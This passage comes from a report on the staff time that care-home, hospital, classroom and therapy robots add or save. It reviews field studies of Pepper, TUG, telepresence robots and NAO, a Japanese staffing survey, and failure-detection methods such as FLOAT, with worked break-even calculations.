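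At that level of use, Pepper was unlikely to save much staff time. Ten care workers on eight-hour shifts work a total of 4,800 minutes. Even if Pepper had freed one of them for all 67 minutes it was in use, it would have saved 1.4% of that time, minus the time spent charging it and choosing a programme. If a care worker stayed for the session, as staff often do with social robots, it saved no time.

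Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describe what appears to be the same trial. They report that staff did better with Pepper when they could easily adapt its activities, and that reliability problems and time pressure hindered them. In follow-up work, researchers gave care professionals at several homes a simple mobile app for changing what the robot did. The staff then used Pepper more and relied less on technicians. Such an app reduces setup work but presumably does nothing about the robot's failures.

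### One delivery robot on two wards

The trouble a robot causes also depends on who has to work with it. In *Robots in organizations* (2008), Mutlu and Forlizzi used ethnographic data from a hospital to study how workflow and surroundings affect people's response to a delivery robot. The robot, a box on wheels called TUG, found its own way along corridors and into lifts, and announced its arrival. According to Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog post about the research, staff on the post-natal ward loved it, and one called it "my buddy", while staff on the oncology ward found it extremely annoying.

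Boinot, in *A robot as a co-worker?*, attributes the wards' opposite reactions to differences in their work. The post-natal ward had fewer critical situations, and its staff had fewer tasks to handle at once. Its maintenance worker didn't have to transport patients and was always there to load the linen. Both wards had the same kind of robot, so a difference in reliability is unlikely to be the main reason.

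If a delivery robot comes to a ward 20 times a shift and needs someone for two minutes each time, it takes up 40 minutes of staff time even when it never fails. The nurses lose no time if the ward has a maintenance worker who is free to help. Otherwise, they lose all 40 minutes in 20 separate interruptions, some of which will come while they are measuring medicine.

### What hospital staff do about unreliable robots

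Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues (2024), in *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, reviewed 40 studies of robots and hospital staff. In five, robots increased workload and errors. In seven, staff appreciated robots for reducing their workload and giving them more time for care. One study, of Taiwanese children's nurses, is counted in both groups.

Seven studies found that robots relieved work and five found that they added it. This count is a poor guide to how often robots add work, because the two groups of studies covered different things. Three of the seven, including the Taiwanese one, were about robots that nurses needed or might one day use. The other four studies that reported more work dealt with real robots: medicine couriers in two American studies, a pharmacy robot, and a bedside robot for inpatients. Nurses imagining a robot probably don't consider failures such as getting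 stuck in a lift. Some of the studies that found relief did involve real robots, so the difference doesn't show that robots always add work.

The evidence on unreliable robots is limited. At a Danish hospital, an employee complained that the robots made errors and didn't do as they were told, and added, "If I want something done, I will do it myself." Staff there later refused to use the robots. Only one other study in Rasmussen and colleagues' review, of robots that delivered medicine in intensive care, reported that staff saw robots as unreliable, and the reviewers have low confidence in the finding. They have moderate confidence, based on three studies, that outages and malfunctions frustrated staff.

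When staff refuse to use a robot, it needs almost no supervision and provides almost no benefit. The care homes and hospitals still using a robot when researchers arrive are therefore likely to be those where it fails least, or where staff mind its failures least.

Staff don't always give up on robots. In four of the studies, they were willing to put up with inconveniences from a robot they found useful, and in nine, their early scepticism faded once they were used to it. Rasmussen and colleagues sorted the obstacles to using robots into seven themes, six of which involve how the hospital organises its work and none of which concerns the technology alone. They conclude that researchers should pay more attention to how robots affect the relationship between employees and hospital procedures, rather than focusing narrowly on what the machines can do.

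### Thirty seconds on a good day

The Double, a screen on wheels that relatives drive from home, saved staff work on some days and added it on others. Ren and colleagues interviewed 22 staff at four Canadian care homes and a hospital. For a tablet call, staff had to fetch the tablet and log the relatives on. A rehabilitation assistant at the hospital only had to put the robot in the patient's room in the morning, which took 30 seconds "if everything is running properly", and the family did the rest. Several staff said the robot lightened their workload.

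The equipment often didn't work properly. Staff at three of the five sites complained that weak Wi-Fi cut calls off. They could have driven the robot to the next resident remotely, but it took so long to reconnect to the network that they found it quicker to carry it. In cramped shared rooms, people knocked the robot off its dock. Once, a care worker nearly tripped over it when a relative started driving it just as she walked in. At one home, a supervisor and a clinical educator checked on the robot whenever they were in, but neither worked evenings or weekends.

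Whether the robot saves staff time overall depends on how often its calls go wrong. Suppose a tablet call takes staff five minutes to set up, a robot call takes half a minute, and a robot call that goes wrong takes another 15 minutes to sort out. The robot then saves time as long as fewer than 30% of its calls go wrong. In the telepresence trial where relatives attempted 29 calls, at least 11 (38%) had some sort of problem, though staff may not have had to deal with every one.

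Better organisation solved some of the problems. At a private care home, the life enrichment coordinator asked a manager to tell the care workers about the robot and put it in the care plan. She said she never found it uncharged after that.

The staff who agreed to interviews tended to have had good experiences with the robot, and two of the paper's co-authors were staff champions who promoted it at work, so the finding that it reduced staff workload is probably too favorable. The interviewees' complaints about charging, Wi-Fi and troubleshooting are more credible because they came from people who liked the robot.

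### Work that a perfect robot would still create

Field studies usually report the work of dealing with a robot's failures together with the work of handling a robot that functions properly. Asking whether the work would remain if the robot never failed separates the two. Sitting with PARO would remain, for example, while rescuing the drinks robot would not.

| Work for staff | Where | If the robot never failed |
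|---|---|---|
| Fetching the lifting robot before each lift | Sakura | Would remain |
| Cleaning, storing and updating robots | Sakura | Would remain |
| Explaining robots to residents | Sakura | Would remain |
| Loading linen | TUG's hospital | Would remain |
| Waiting for a robot to finish with the lift | Norwegian hospital | Would remain |
| Watching robots in use | Sakura | Would partly remain |
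| Sorting out a lost Wi-Fi connection | Canadian sites | Would go |
| Charging a robot that missed its dock | Canadian care home | Would go |
| Doing the robot's job by hand | Danish hospital | Would go |

Rasmussen and colleagues quote a Norwegian example in which a nurse was in a lift with a patient from the recovery room when a delivery robot overrode the controls. The nurse and patient ended up in the basement, waiting for the robot to finish. The robot caused this delay while doing what its task required.

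Watching a robot is harder to classify. If staff knew that Pepper never failed, they would have no reason to watch the machine, but they might still have to watch the resident. Wright cites another home that reorganised its routines because people with advanced dementia reacted to PARO in ways that required closer observation. A remotely operated robot, such as the one in Nettleton, Brown and colleagues' *Välkky's voyage on to a hospital ward* (2024), occupies its operator whenever it is in use, however reliable it is.

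The distinction affects how much a home gains from a more reliable robot. In the break-even sums, the drinks robot with a 95% success rate took up 96 minutes of the care worker's shift. Monitoring and recovery accounted for 76 of them, so a robot that never failed, and that she trusted enough not to watch, would save most of that time. Fixing every fault in Hug would barely help, because staff would still have to push it from room to room. Nobody timed the separate tasks at Sakura or the Canadian sites, so we can't tell what share of the extra work came from failures.

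### More staff in Japanese homes with robots

In *Robots and labor in the service sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) studied staffing using the 2017 survey of about 860 Japanese care homes, rather than observing staff at work. According to Stanford APARC, they sorted the robots into transfer aids, which help staff lift residents; mobility robots, which help residents move, wash or use the toilet; and monitoring and communication systems. The last group includes both social robots and sensors that alert staff when someone has fallen or slipped out of bed.

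A simple comparison of homes with and without robots would be misleading, because a well-run home might both buy robots and keep its staff. Vogt and Koenig, who have written about robotic devices in Japanese care, also point out that many homes try several remedies for staff shortages at once.

Eggleston and colleagues therefore used government subsidies as an instrumental variable, meaning something that makes some homes more likely to have robots but affects their staffing in no other way. From 2015, Japan's central government gave prefectures money to help homes buy care robots, and the prefectures introduced subsidies at different times and of differing generosity. According to the World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots in the service sector* (2021), the subsidy covered half the cost of a robot up to 100,000 yen, or roughly $900 at the time. By the 2018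 financial year, 36 of the 47 prefectures offered one.

To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose 20% of homes have robots in prefectures without a subsidy and 30% in prefectures with one. Suppose also that homes in the subsidised prefectures have 2.6% more staff on average. If the subsidy affects staffing only through robots, the whole difference must come from the extra 10% of homes that bought them, so robots must have raised staffing in those homes by 26%.

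The weak point of this method is its assumption that subsidies are linked to staffing only through robots. A prefecture that subsidised robots may also have paid for staff training, or it may already have had a worse shortage. In the example, a 1% difference in staffing from any such cause would shift the estimate by ten percentage points.

The actual estimates were 28% more care workers, 39% more nurses and about 26% more total staff, along with significantly fewer problems keeping them. All of the growth was among non-regular employees, who have flexible and often part-time contracts. At a home the size of Sakura, 28% would mean about ten more care workers, which is surprisingly many for robots bought because of a $900 subsidy. An effect that large is possible if lighter work helped the homes fill vacancies, but its direction seems more trustworthy than its size.

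Using data that followed nursing homes over time, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025) found in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* that employment and retention rose as homes adopted robots. The link was strongest for non-regular care workers and for monitoring robots. As robots took over more of the tasks they were designed for, care workers put more effort into "human touch" tasks. In homes with robots, staff restrained residents less often, and fewer residents had pressure ulcers.

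### Whether the two sides conflict

The economists' survey dates from 2017 and Wright did his fieldwork in Japan between 2016 and 2020, so better technology can't explain why the economists' results look so much more favourable than his. Both studies are too old to show how well the robots of 2026 would do.

Part of the explanation is that the robots were different. Nobody has to fetch a bed sensor or introduce it to the residents, and it lets carers skip some of their checks on people who are asleep. One of the Canadian homes had one staff member for every 25 residents at night. If she looks in on each of them four times, for a minute each time, her checks take 100 minutes. If sensors let her skip half of those checks, she saves 50 minutes. If each false alarm takes her three minutes, she still saves time overall with up to 16 a night, or about two for every three residents. This estimate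 leaves out missed falls, which would matter far more.

Georgadarellis and colleagues (2026) conclude that robots in nursing are currently best suited to auxiliary and background roles. Bed sensors and vacuum cleaners fit that description much better than Pepper does. Differences between the robots don't explain everything, however, because the survey also covered lifting aids, and Sakura's staff liked a lifting robot least.

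The studies also measured different things. The survey found an increase in staff, but this does not show whether the robots saved more work than they created. Robots could make the work lighter, so that people stay and others are willing to join. They could also create tasks, such as cleaning, moving and charging the robots, which a home then hires part-timers to do. Wright expected something like the second. He argued that robots would displace human labour without replacing it, and might make care work less secure and less valued. The increase was entirely in non-regular staff, which is consistent with his argument.

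The improvement in retention is the best evidence that the work got lighter, since more people should have left if the robots had only added to the load. But hiring more staff could have improved retention on its own. With ten more care workers, Sakura would have gone from about 2.2 residents per care worker to 1.7, which would have made everyone's shift easier even without the robots. The extra staff could also explain the drop in pressure ulcers, because staff with more time can turn residents more often.

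The evidence from nurses' pay is also inconclusive. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, an earlier version of the research, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021) found that regular nurses earned less per month in homes that adopted robots, and they took this as a sign of a lighter burden. But the nurses might equally have earned less because part-timers had taken over some of their better-paid shifts.

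So the two sides needn't conflict, but the survey can't show that the robots meet the test in premise 5 by taking over more work than they add. Testing that would require timing how staff spend their shifts before and after a robot arrives. If a home bought the drinks robot and then hired a part-timer to load and rescue it, the hire would count towards the rise in employment whether or not the care worker with six residents had saved any time.

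## Classrooms and therapy: what teachers do when a robot joins

For *Teaching in a collaborative mathematic learning activity*, Ekström, Pareto and Ljungblad (2024) recorded a teacher at a Swedish primary school running the same lesson with and without a robot, which is close to the comparison that the Japanese survey lacks. A classroom or therapy robot is usually talking with the child, so when it fails, the adult stays and tries to repair the conversation, whereas the care worker has to leave the room when the drinks robot fails.

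### The same lesson with a child and with a robot

Ten pupils aged 12 or 13 each taught a mathematics game twice, once to a child three years younger and once to Pepper, the humanoid robot that Sakura's staff also tried. The idea, known as learning by teaching, is that pupils understand something better if they explain it. Each player had four cards showing numbers as coloured blocks, and the two had to agree on a pair of cards that made a given sum. The researchers programmed Pepper to act like a curious beginner who asked about the pupil's strategy and praised good moves. Sessions lasted about 25 minutes. The pupils' usual mathematics teacher stayed nearby and helped as she saw fit, and a technical facilitator looked after the robot.

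| | Teaching a younger child | Teaching the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching actions by the teacher | 670 | 1,056 |
| Teacher's interactions with the older pupil | 574 | 930 |
| Teacher's interactions with the younger child or robot | 436 | 15 |
| Share of the session the teacher spent talking | 30.4% | 33.0% |

The teacher watched in silence for about two-thirds of the time, whether a pupil worked with another child or with the robot, Pepper, but what she talked about changed a great deal. With two children, she asked them to explain their thinking, helped with calculations and praised them for working together. With the robot, she mostly helped the pupil and Pepper to communicate. She told pupils what to say ("Say 40!"), warned them that long sentences didn't work, and explained what Pepper was doing when it imitated a helicopter after a win. When Pepper seemed absent, she told the pupil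 that it was tired.

If the misunderstandings went on, she dictated the answers to the robot's mathematics questions word for word. This kept the game moving, but the pupils were supposed to work out and explain the answers themselves. Ekström and colleagues think dictating answers may have reduced the pupils' chances to learn mathematics.

The jump from 670 to 1,056 teaching actions exaggerates the extra work, partly because of how the researchers counted. A remark to both children was one teaching action but two interactions, and a single interaction about the robot often contained several teaching actions. There were slightly fewer teacher interactions with the robot, 945 against 1,010. But the facilitator had another 230 interactions with the pupils who were teaching the robot, and hardly any with the pairs of children. That is 23 a session, or nearly one a minute. A school that bought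 the same robot would probably have no facilitator, so the teacher would have to do at least some of this work.

The teacher interacted with each older pupil about 60% more often when the robot was present. This doesn't necessarily contradict premise 4, that attention to the robot comes at the expense of the person served, because much of the extra attention was on the robot's behalf, as when care staff had to translate for a robot. The robot sessions also had only one learner, while in the other sessions two learners shared the teacher's 25 minutes.

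Pepper did relieve her of some work by giving the pupil feedback, whereas the younger children tended to be quiet and left more of the encouragement to her.

The study followed only one teacher, so it can't show how much extra work a robot makes for teachers in general. Another teacher might have let the pupils struggle for longer, and Ekström and colleagues say the study is too small for tests of statistical significance. The classroom and the teacher were real, but researchers ran the equipment and she supervised one pair at a time. She and most of the older pupils had helped to design the robot, so newcomers would probably need more help than they did. The study is better evidence about the kind of work a talking robot creates, because the pupils, game and teacher were the same in both conditions. It also suggests that giving every pupil in a class of 24 one session would take ten hours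 of the teacher's time.

### Trouble every 75 seconds

An earlier trial in the same project shows the problems the adults were trying to fix. For *Trouble and Repair in Child–Robot Interaction* (2020), Serholt, Pareto and colleagues put Pepper in two Swedish schools, where children aged eight and ten took turns teaching it a simpler version of the game while their classmates watched. The researchers analysed 3 hours and 15 minutes of video of 33 children, looking for anything that disrupted the interaction.

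Trouble and attempts to repair it took up 26.4% of the video, and only one child had none. Serholt and colleagues counted 156 causes of trouble, about one for every 75 seconds of play. In just over half of them, the robot failed to reply aloud when the child expected it to. It also made irrelevant comments, interrupted children mid-explanation, and sometimes turned its back on them. The two researchers who coded the videos agreed on about three-quarters of their codes in a sample they checked, so the exact numbers are a little uncertain.

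The children worked hard to be understood. They spoke louder, moved closer, cut their answers down to one word or pointed at the screen. One boy gave the robot, Pepper, the same answer three times, the last time standing on his toes right in front of it, before it moved on. Others talked over the robot or gave up. Pepper waited 45 seconds for an answer before moving on, so eight-year-olds who had already answered had a long wait.

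Two adults helped each group of three or four children. One was a researcher who had taught for 15 years, and the other ran the equipment. They often stepped in before a child asked, suggesting phrases the robot would recognise or turning it to face the child. Serholt and colleagues suspect this is why most of the trouble didn't end in complete breakdown. They cite an earlier study by Serholt of a robot tutor, in which breakdowns distressed some children, and a follow-up in which children still remembered the breakdowns three years later.

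They conclude that nobody should expect children to have the skills to repair all this themselves, and they cite research implying that children shouldn't be alone with educational robots at all. If that is right, a classroom robot has almost no neglect time, however well it works on a given day, because the teacher can't go and do something else. Other researchers left a robot unsupervised in a classroom for four months. They did all maintenance after school, so the children sometimes couldn't use it as planned during the day.

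### Pepper with a script and with a language model

In an article for The Conversation, a professor of education describes similar problems when taking Pepper into a US public elementary and middle school. Bells, loudspeaker announcements and nearby conversations made the robot lose track of what pupils were saying. Its dialogue was scripted, so it could answer "How old are you?" but not "What age are you?" Some pupils quickly learned which phrases worked, while others kept talking to it as they would to a person and got very frustrated. The teachers were also disappointed that it couldn't bring them coffee.

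A robot that uses a language model doesn't need a script. Sievers (2025), in *A Humanoid Social Robot as a Teaching Assistant in the Classroom*, connected Pepper to GPT-4 and took it three times to a ninth-grade biology class of about 18 pupils in Germany. He gave the model the teacher's handouts on the nervous system and told it to explain the material in small steps and ask questions. Groups of four or five pupils spent about ten minutes with the robot in a separate room while the teacher taught the others.

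The robot could now answer almost any question, but it often didn't hear the question properly. Pupils had to speak loudly, and without hesitating because it couldn't tell a pause for thought from the end of a sentence. A true-or-false quiz worked well because the answers were short. After the third visit, 16 of the 18 pupils said the robot was a useful addition to their lessons, and the other two said it partly was. The pupils rated its competence at about 24 out of 30, despite the failures. One objection was that looking something up on a phone would have been quicker.

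This arrangement could save a teacher some work, since she has four or five fewer pupils for ten minutes at a time. But Sievers didn't measure her workload, and he brought and programmed the robot himself. If Pepper had run into problems as often as it did in Sweden, each group would have had about eight per turn. Fifteen-year-olds can deal with many of these by repeating themselves, but when they can't, the teacher has to leave 13 pupils in one room to help five in another.

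Mishearing may be the easiest of these faults to fix, because much of it comes from the speech recognition software the robots were sold with, which developers can replace. It is harder for a robot to tell which child in a noisy group is speaking and whether that child has finished.

### Whether a breakdown can teach

Time spent on a robot's failures isn't entirely lost if pupils learn from them. The article in The Conversation argues that struggling with a robot's limits shows pupils how complicated human conversation is and how hard it is to program a machine to imitate it. This is most plausible when robots are the subject of the lesson. In a mathematics lesson, having to say "twelve" four times teaches a pupil something about speech recognition, but it takes time from the addition the teacher had planned to teach.

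In *Anticipating breakdowns with Kaspar*, Moros, Holthaus and colleagues studied how children reacted to robot failures in a programming lesson. Kaspar is a child-sized humanoid robot that sits on a table and can move its face, head and arms. Pupils aged 7 to 11 at an English primary school worked in pairs for 80 minutes, using the block-based language Scratch to make it express emotions. The researchers didn't plant any faults. Before starting, 90 of the pupils ticked the problems they expected, and afterwards they reported what had gone wrong.

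Forty-four of the 90 children reported a problem. Most often, the robot or part of it stopped working. More than half had expected trouble with the sound, but only two reported any. Children who had problems still rated the session 4.52 out of 5 for fun on average, compared with 4.8 among those who had none.

Moros and colleagues suggest that failures don't stop pupils from enjoying a session and getting value from it. Their evidence is stronger for enjoyment than for value, because they asked whether the session was fun and whether the children wanted to do it again, but didn't test what they had learned. Adults also protected the children from the worst failures. When a pair couldn't fix a problem, a researcher or a member of the teaching staff did, so that everyone got a full session. About half the children reported a fault, so at least four or five of the ten pairs in a full session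 would have had one, which is a lot of calls for one teacher to answer in 80 minutes.

The children also couldn't tell whether their program or the robot was at fault. A child who has written correct code and sees the arm stay still may conclude that the code is wrong. To learn the right lesson from the failure, the child needs somebody who knows the difference to come over and explain it. The teacher's time then does go to the pupil, so what children learn from breakdowns can make supervision worthwhile, but it doesn't reduce the amount of supervision needed.

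### When the robot is a pupil

Telepresence robots raise a different problem, because a child uses them to attend class from home. For *Robots for learning*, Ahumada-Newhart and Eccles (2025) interviewed 60 American teachers between 2016 and 2022 about classes in which a pupil used a Double or a similar robot.

Lecturing was affected most. Of the 54 teachers who described the robot's effect on lessons to the whole class, 20 had trouble with what the pupil could see, ten with what the pupil could hear, and five with moving the robot. The other 19 reported no problems. One teacher usually had to take the robot apart and remove the iPad so that the pupil could see a laboratory experiment. Another found it hard to watch the robot and the class together. A third said that class time was spent "trying to fix her hearing or her seeing".

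Much of the work came before the lesson. Of 21 teachers who talked about preparation, 14 said the robot added to it, for instance because they had to scan every worksheet. Six noticed no change, and one said the robot saved work, because the pupil would otherwise have missed six weeks and needed help to catch up. Teachers also rearranged their rooms. In one class, they marked the positions of the desks with tape, because the pupil ran into any that had moved.

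Group work went better. Of the 37 teachers who discussed it, 22 found the robot helpful or had no problems, and only three called it challenging. The other pupils could carry the robot, pass a microphone round or do the hands-on steps while their absent classmate gave instructions. Ahumada-Newhart and Eccles think teachers minded the robot less because pupils shared the troubleshooting.

These are teachers' recollections in interviews of 10 to 30 minutes, so they show which problems teachers noticed but not how many minutes they lost. The telepresence robot is easier to supervise than Pepper in one way, because when it fails, the child using it from home knows she can't hear and can text the teacher. But the teacher can't ignore the text for long, because the child is missing the lesson until the teacher responds.

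### Hidden operators and supervised autonomy

In therapy, researchers have often avoided broken conversations by having a person secretly control the robot, a method they call Wizard of Oz operation. Maure and Bruno (2025) explain in *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* that an operator, often the experimenter and often out of the user's sight, usually controls some or all of what the robot senses, says and does. The 2016 review *Mapping Robots to Therapy and Educational Objectives for Children with Autism* found this method in 19 studies, or 60%. The robot ran by itself in ten studies and partly by itself in three.

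A hidden operator is useful because children with autism may react in ways that no programmer expected. *Assisted Robots in Therapies for Children with Autism in Early Childhood* gives the example of Probo, a soft robot that looks like a stuffed elephant, and its operator can adapt at once to such reactions. Maure and Bruno add that human control can make sense where safety is critical, or where it must be clear who is responsible for a mistake.

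There are serious objections to this method, though. It requires the operator to deceive the child, and some researchers argue that it isn't really interaction with a robot, just two people communicating through one. It is also hard to sustain for months outside a research project. The operator is busy for almost the whole session, so a session that used to need only a therapist now needs an operator too. If the therapist does both jobs, she has to choose the robot's next move while watching the child's response to the last one.

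Making the robot fully autonomous creates its own problems. *Developing Kaspar* (Wood, Zaraki and colleagues, 2019) explains that an operator controlled everything the first version did, while the second could play a collaborative game on its own, using motion controllers strapped to the players' arms. The game helped the children who could play it to collaborate better, but its fixed format excluded children more severely affected by autism, who needed an adult to adapt the game during play. The controllers could also come loose or distract the children. From then on, the team aimed for a robot that did some things itself and left others to an adult.

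One form of this middle way is supervised autonomy, in which the robot chooses its own actions while a person watches and can overrule it. *Understanding Emotions in Children with Developmental Disabilities during Robot Therapy Using EDA* describes an example using NAO, the robot that led children's rehabilitation exercises. The robot works out what emotion the child is showing and responds with a movement. Its eyes light up to show which emotion it has recognised. If the therapist thinks the robot is wrong or the session should move on, she takes control with a numeric keypad.

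The therapist no longer has to decide everything the robot does, but she has to check its decisions. If the robot makes a judgement every 20 seconds and she needs two seconds to check it against the child's face, she would spend three minutes of a 30-minute session checking. That is far less time than operating the robot throughout, and because the lights are on the robot's face, she doesn't have to turn away to a laptop. But she would have to make 90 checks a session, and if the robot is nearly always right, she may become complacent and stop making them. A robot that learned from her corrections could need fewer checks over time.

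Supervision of this sort is now common beyond autism work. According to *Social robots in cognitive and speech rehabilitation for children with cerebral palsy*, a December 2025 review, partly autonomous robots are the most common type in that field. They typically run set exercises or games, usually with a therapist supervising.

### A robot that asks for little

The NAO rehabilitation robot at the Royal Children's Hospital in Melbourne exercises with children, many of whom are recovering from surgery for cerebral palsy. Its designers wanted it to ask for help as rarely as possible, and *Adapting a General Purpose Social Robot for Paediatric Rehabilitation through In-situ Design* explains what they gave up to achieve this.

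One exercise called for the robot to stand up from a chair, but the chair could slip or be in the wrong place, so the robot crouched instead. Therapists wanted to reorder the exercises during a session, but the team fixed the order in advance because the robot was more likely to fail when changing between some positions. Speech recognition was unreliable, so children and therapists could tap the robot's head to continue, and lights around the buttons flashed until a tap registered. Most people switched to tapping after the robot first misheard them. The robot waited only two seconds for a spoken answer, compared with 45 for Pepper, then said something general and carried on.

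The robot completed the whole programme in nine of 14 sessions with nine children. Only one of the other five sessions ended early because of a system error. Therapists cut two short because the child was tired or frustrated, and two stopped because the child disliked or feared the robot. The robot also fell over during a farewell dance, and it once ran out of battery after back-to-back sessions, so an engineer had to restart it.

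The help the robot needed from therapists, such as rolling it onto its side or putting a towel under its knee, took less than a minute, or under 5% of a 20-minute session. The taps were more frequent, but children who could reach the robot often did them themselves and seemed to enjoy it. Therapists also did some unnecessary work, laying the robot on its back for exercises because nobody had told them it could lie down by itself.

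These results come from a trial in which a researcher entered each child's programme beforehand and an engineer monitored the software from behind a one-way mirror. The robot couldn't detect whether a child was doing an exercise correctly, so it gave the same encouragement either way, and its counting sometimes fell out of step with the child's. The therapist therefore had to watch the child as closely as before, which is her job and would be necessary even if the robot never failed. Such a robot doesn't free the therapist, but it can improve a session, and three of the four parents who filled in questionnaires said it kept their child focused.

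The team hopes eventually to save the therapist's time by letting nurses and parents run extra sessions on the ward or at home. Children on the ward may have three sessions a day, and a therapist can't be at all of them. Parents were keen on the idea, although one of the four strongly disagreed that they could use the robot without help.

### Watching through the door

Mobirobot, a more recent system built on NAO, shows how much supervision therapists still want. *Interprofessional and Agile Development of Mobirobot* (Dyck, Galetzka and colleagues, 2026) describes three years of work with therapists in Bielefeld, Germany. The robot leads exercises for children who have had abdominal surgery or broken a leg, and for young psychiatric patients with conditions such as depression.

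In physiotherapy, a therapist is always in the room to make sure the child does the exercises properly. In the psychiatric clinic, children can train with the robot alone in a gym, and those with social anxiety liked this better than the usual group class. The therapists still wanted to watch and be able to step in if necessary. The children didn't want a camera recording them, so therapists watched through a window in the door. They could also pause or stop the robot from a tablet, which displayed the robot's battery level and warned if its joints were overheating. Physiotherapists considered the pause and stop buttons essential, because the robot can't yet adapt fully to a child who is struggling.

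The developers removed several sources of failure. After explaining an exercise, an early version of the robot asked whether the child had understood, but it misheard the answers so often that the therapist had to enter them by hand. The developers also dropped the heart-rate watches because they kept malfunctioning. On the gym floor, the robot turned slightly every time it stood up and had its back to the child after a few exercises, so the developers programmed it to walk back to its starting position. When staff can't solve a problem with the printed guide, a developer connects remotely if the hospital's internet is working.

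Dyck and colleagues are still running their feasibility study, so there are no figures yet for how long therapists spend watching from the door. The programme for psychiatric patients lasts 30 minutes. If a therapist has to watch all of it, one child's session takes as much of her time as an individual session without a robot, and she could have taught a whole group in that time. If a half-minute check every five minutes is enough, she spends three minutes.

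The robot could be worthwhile even in the first case. One shy boy did all his physiotherapy exercises with Mobirobot, and his mother thought he probably wouldn't have done any without it. A teenager who can't face a group class may likewise exercise only if the therapist is outside the room.

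## Robots that report their own failures and learn from help

If Mobirobot reliably called the therapist when something went wrong, she could work with another child instead of watching it through the gym door. Noticing failures would then take little of her attention, and premise 3 would be much weaker. For this to work, the robot has to estimate whether it is failing, decide whether the estimate justifies interrupting her, and tell her what is wrong. Most of the recent work on these problems uses robot arms in laboratories, without carers or people receiving care.

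### How a robot can tell that it is failing

The simplest way for a robot to decide when to call for help is a fixed rule. Jiang and colleagues tried two in a study where participants supervised a four-legged robot while checking photographs. The robot called for help if it had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds, or if it had explored no new ground for 10 seconds. Such rules are easy to understand, but they don't distinguish a stuck robot from one waiting for a walker to pass. A drinks robot using the 12-second rule at eleven in the morning might call the care worker on every trip.

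Another method compares the robot's current run with runs that went well. Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, did this for robot arms with a detector called FLOAT, which works as follows:

1. A person demonstrates the task 50 times by remote control. The software turns the camera images from each demonstration into a sequence of numbers summarising what the robot saw.
2. While the robot works, the software does the same with the new images. It then calculates how closely the run so far matches each demonstration, and the distance to the nearest one becomes the robot's score.
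3. The developers collect scores from successful runs and set a threshold near the top of them, for example at the 95th percentile. The system adjusts the threshold after misses and false alarms.
4. If the score goes above the threshold, the robot calls an operator.

A threshold at the 95th percentile means that about one good run in 20 will set off a false alarm. The method also misses failures that look like successful runs. If the demonstrations were good drinks deliveries, it would flag a run in which the robot tipped over a cup, but not one in which the robot took Mrs Novak's tea to her neighbour.

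Yu and colleagues report that their failure detector, FLOAT, averaged nearly 95% accuracy on four tasks, including folding a towel and putting a mango in a drawer. They define accuracy as the average of the share of failed runs that the detector flagged and the share of successful runs that it did not flag. In a separate comparison, FLOAT scored 94.5% on pouring marbles into a bowl but only 80.2% on hanging a mug on a holder. Even with perfect scores on the other two tasks, those figures would average 93.7%, so the reported average is probably a little high. FLOAT also reacts only once a run has gone off course, and it was sometimes slow to detect small early mistakes.

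A third method uses the uncertainty of the robot's own control model. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) uses a vision-language-action model that generates movements as a string of tokens, much as a language model generates text. For each token, the model gives every candidate a probability, *p*. The entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, measures how widely the probability is spread. It is about 0.2 bits for a 97%/3% split between two candidates and 1 bit for an even split. A small second model uses the entropy and three related measures for every token in the next movement to decide whether the robot should make the movement or ask for help.

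Karli and colleagues trained two versions of this second model and tested them on tasks in a toy kitchen, such as lifting a carrot. They trained one version on runs in which an expert had marked whether the robot needed help at each step. It detected 78% of the steps where the robot needed help, and 80% of its requests were justified. They trained the other only on labels showing which runs had failed. It detected 19% of the steps where the robot needed help, though 85% of its requests were justified.

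The better-informed version also asked more often when nothing was wrong, about 0.7 times per successful run compared with 0.1 for the other version. A drinks robot that asked at the higher rate would send the care worker about 27 requests a shift on deliveries that would have succeeded anyway.

Karli's method *Ask Before You Act* (2025) also uses token-level uncertainty to decide when the robot should ask a person to correct it. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* describes this decision as a trade-off between completing the task and burdening the person unnecessarily, and it considers uncertainty-based intervention immature.

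Part of the difficulty is that a robot can be unsure without failing, as when it hesitates between several ways of grasping a cup that would all work. It can also be confident and wrong, as it would be with Mrs Novak's tea.

### What a detector costs in a shift

The detector imagined earlier catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes. On the 95% drinks robot, it would make 5.6 calls a shift, of which 1.8 would be real and 3.8 false. If the care worker needs eight minutes for a real call and three for a false one, she would spend 14.4 + 11.4 = 25.8 minutes a shift on calls. Without a detector, she spent 76 minutes watching the robot for a quarter of its running time and rescuing it.

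This detector is about as good as FLOAT. When the robot poured marbles, FLOAT caught 98% of failures and flagged 9% of successes as failures. When the robot hung the mug, it caught 78% of failures and flagged 18% of successes.

The 26 minutes don't include the failures that the detector misses. These happen about once every five shifts, and fixing them adds an average of 1.6 minutes a shift. She also has to check on the robot to find them. A robot with a 99.5% success rate and no detector would have silent failures equally often, and the best interval between checks on that robot was 49 minutes. At that interval, she makes about five one-minute checks a shift, which brings her total to 32 minutes.

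That is still less than half of 76 minutes, but the 76 assumes that she watches much more than she needs to. If she had no detector and looked at the robot every 15 minutes, the best interval for a 95% robot, she would spend about 16 minutes looking and 16 on recovery, which is also 32 in total. The detector would therefore save her no time over this schedule, but it would cut the total time that failures go unnoticed from about 15 minutes a shift to five, and it wouldn't rely on her to keep to a schedule.

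Moving the detector's threshold changes how many of its mistakes are misses and how many are false alarms. The strict and sensitive settings in this table are invented to show the effect.

| Setting | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Calls per shift | Share of calls that are real | Time on false calls | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 1% | 1.6 | 76% | 1 minute | 4 every 5 shifts |
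| Middle | 90% | 10% | 5.6 | 32% | 11 minutes | 1 every 5 shifts |
| Sensitive | 99% | 30% | 13.4 | 15% | 34 minutes | 1 every 50 shifts |

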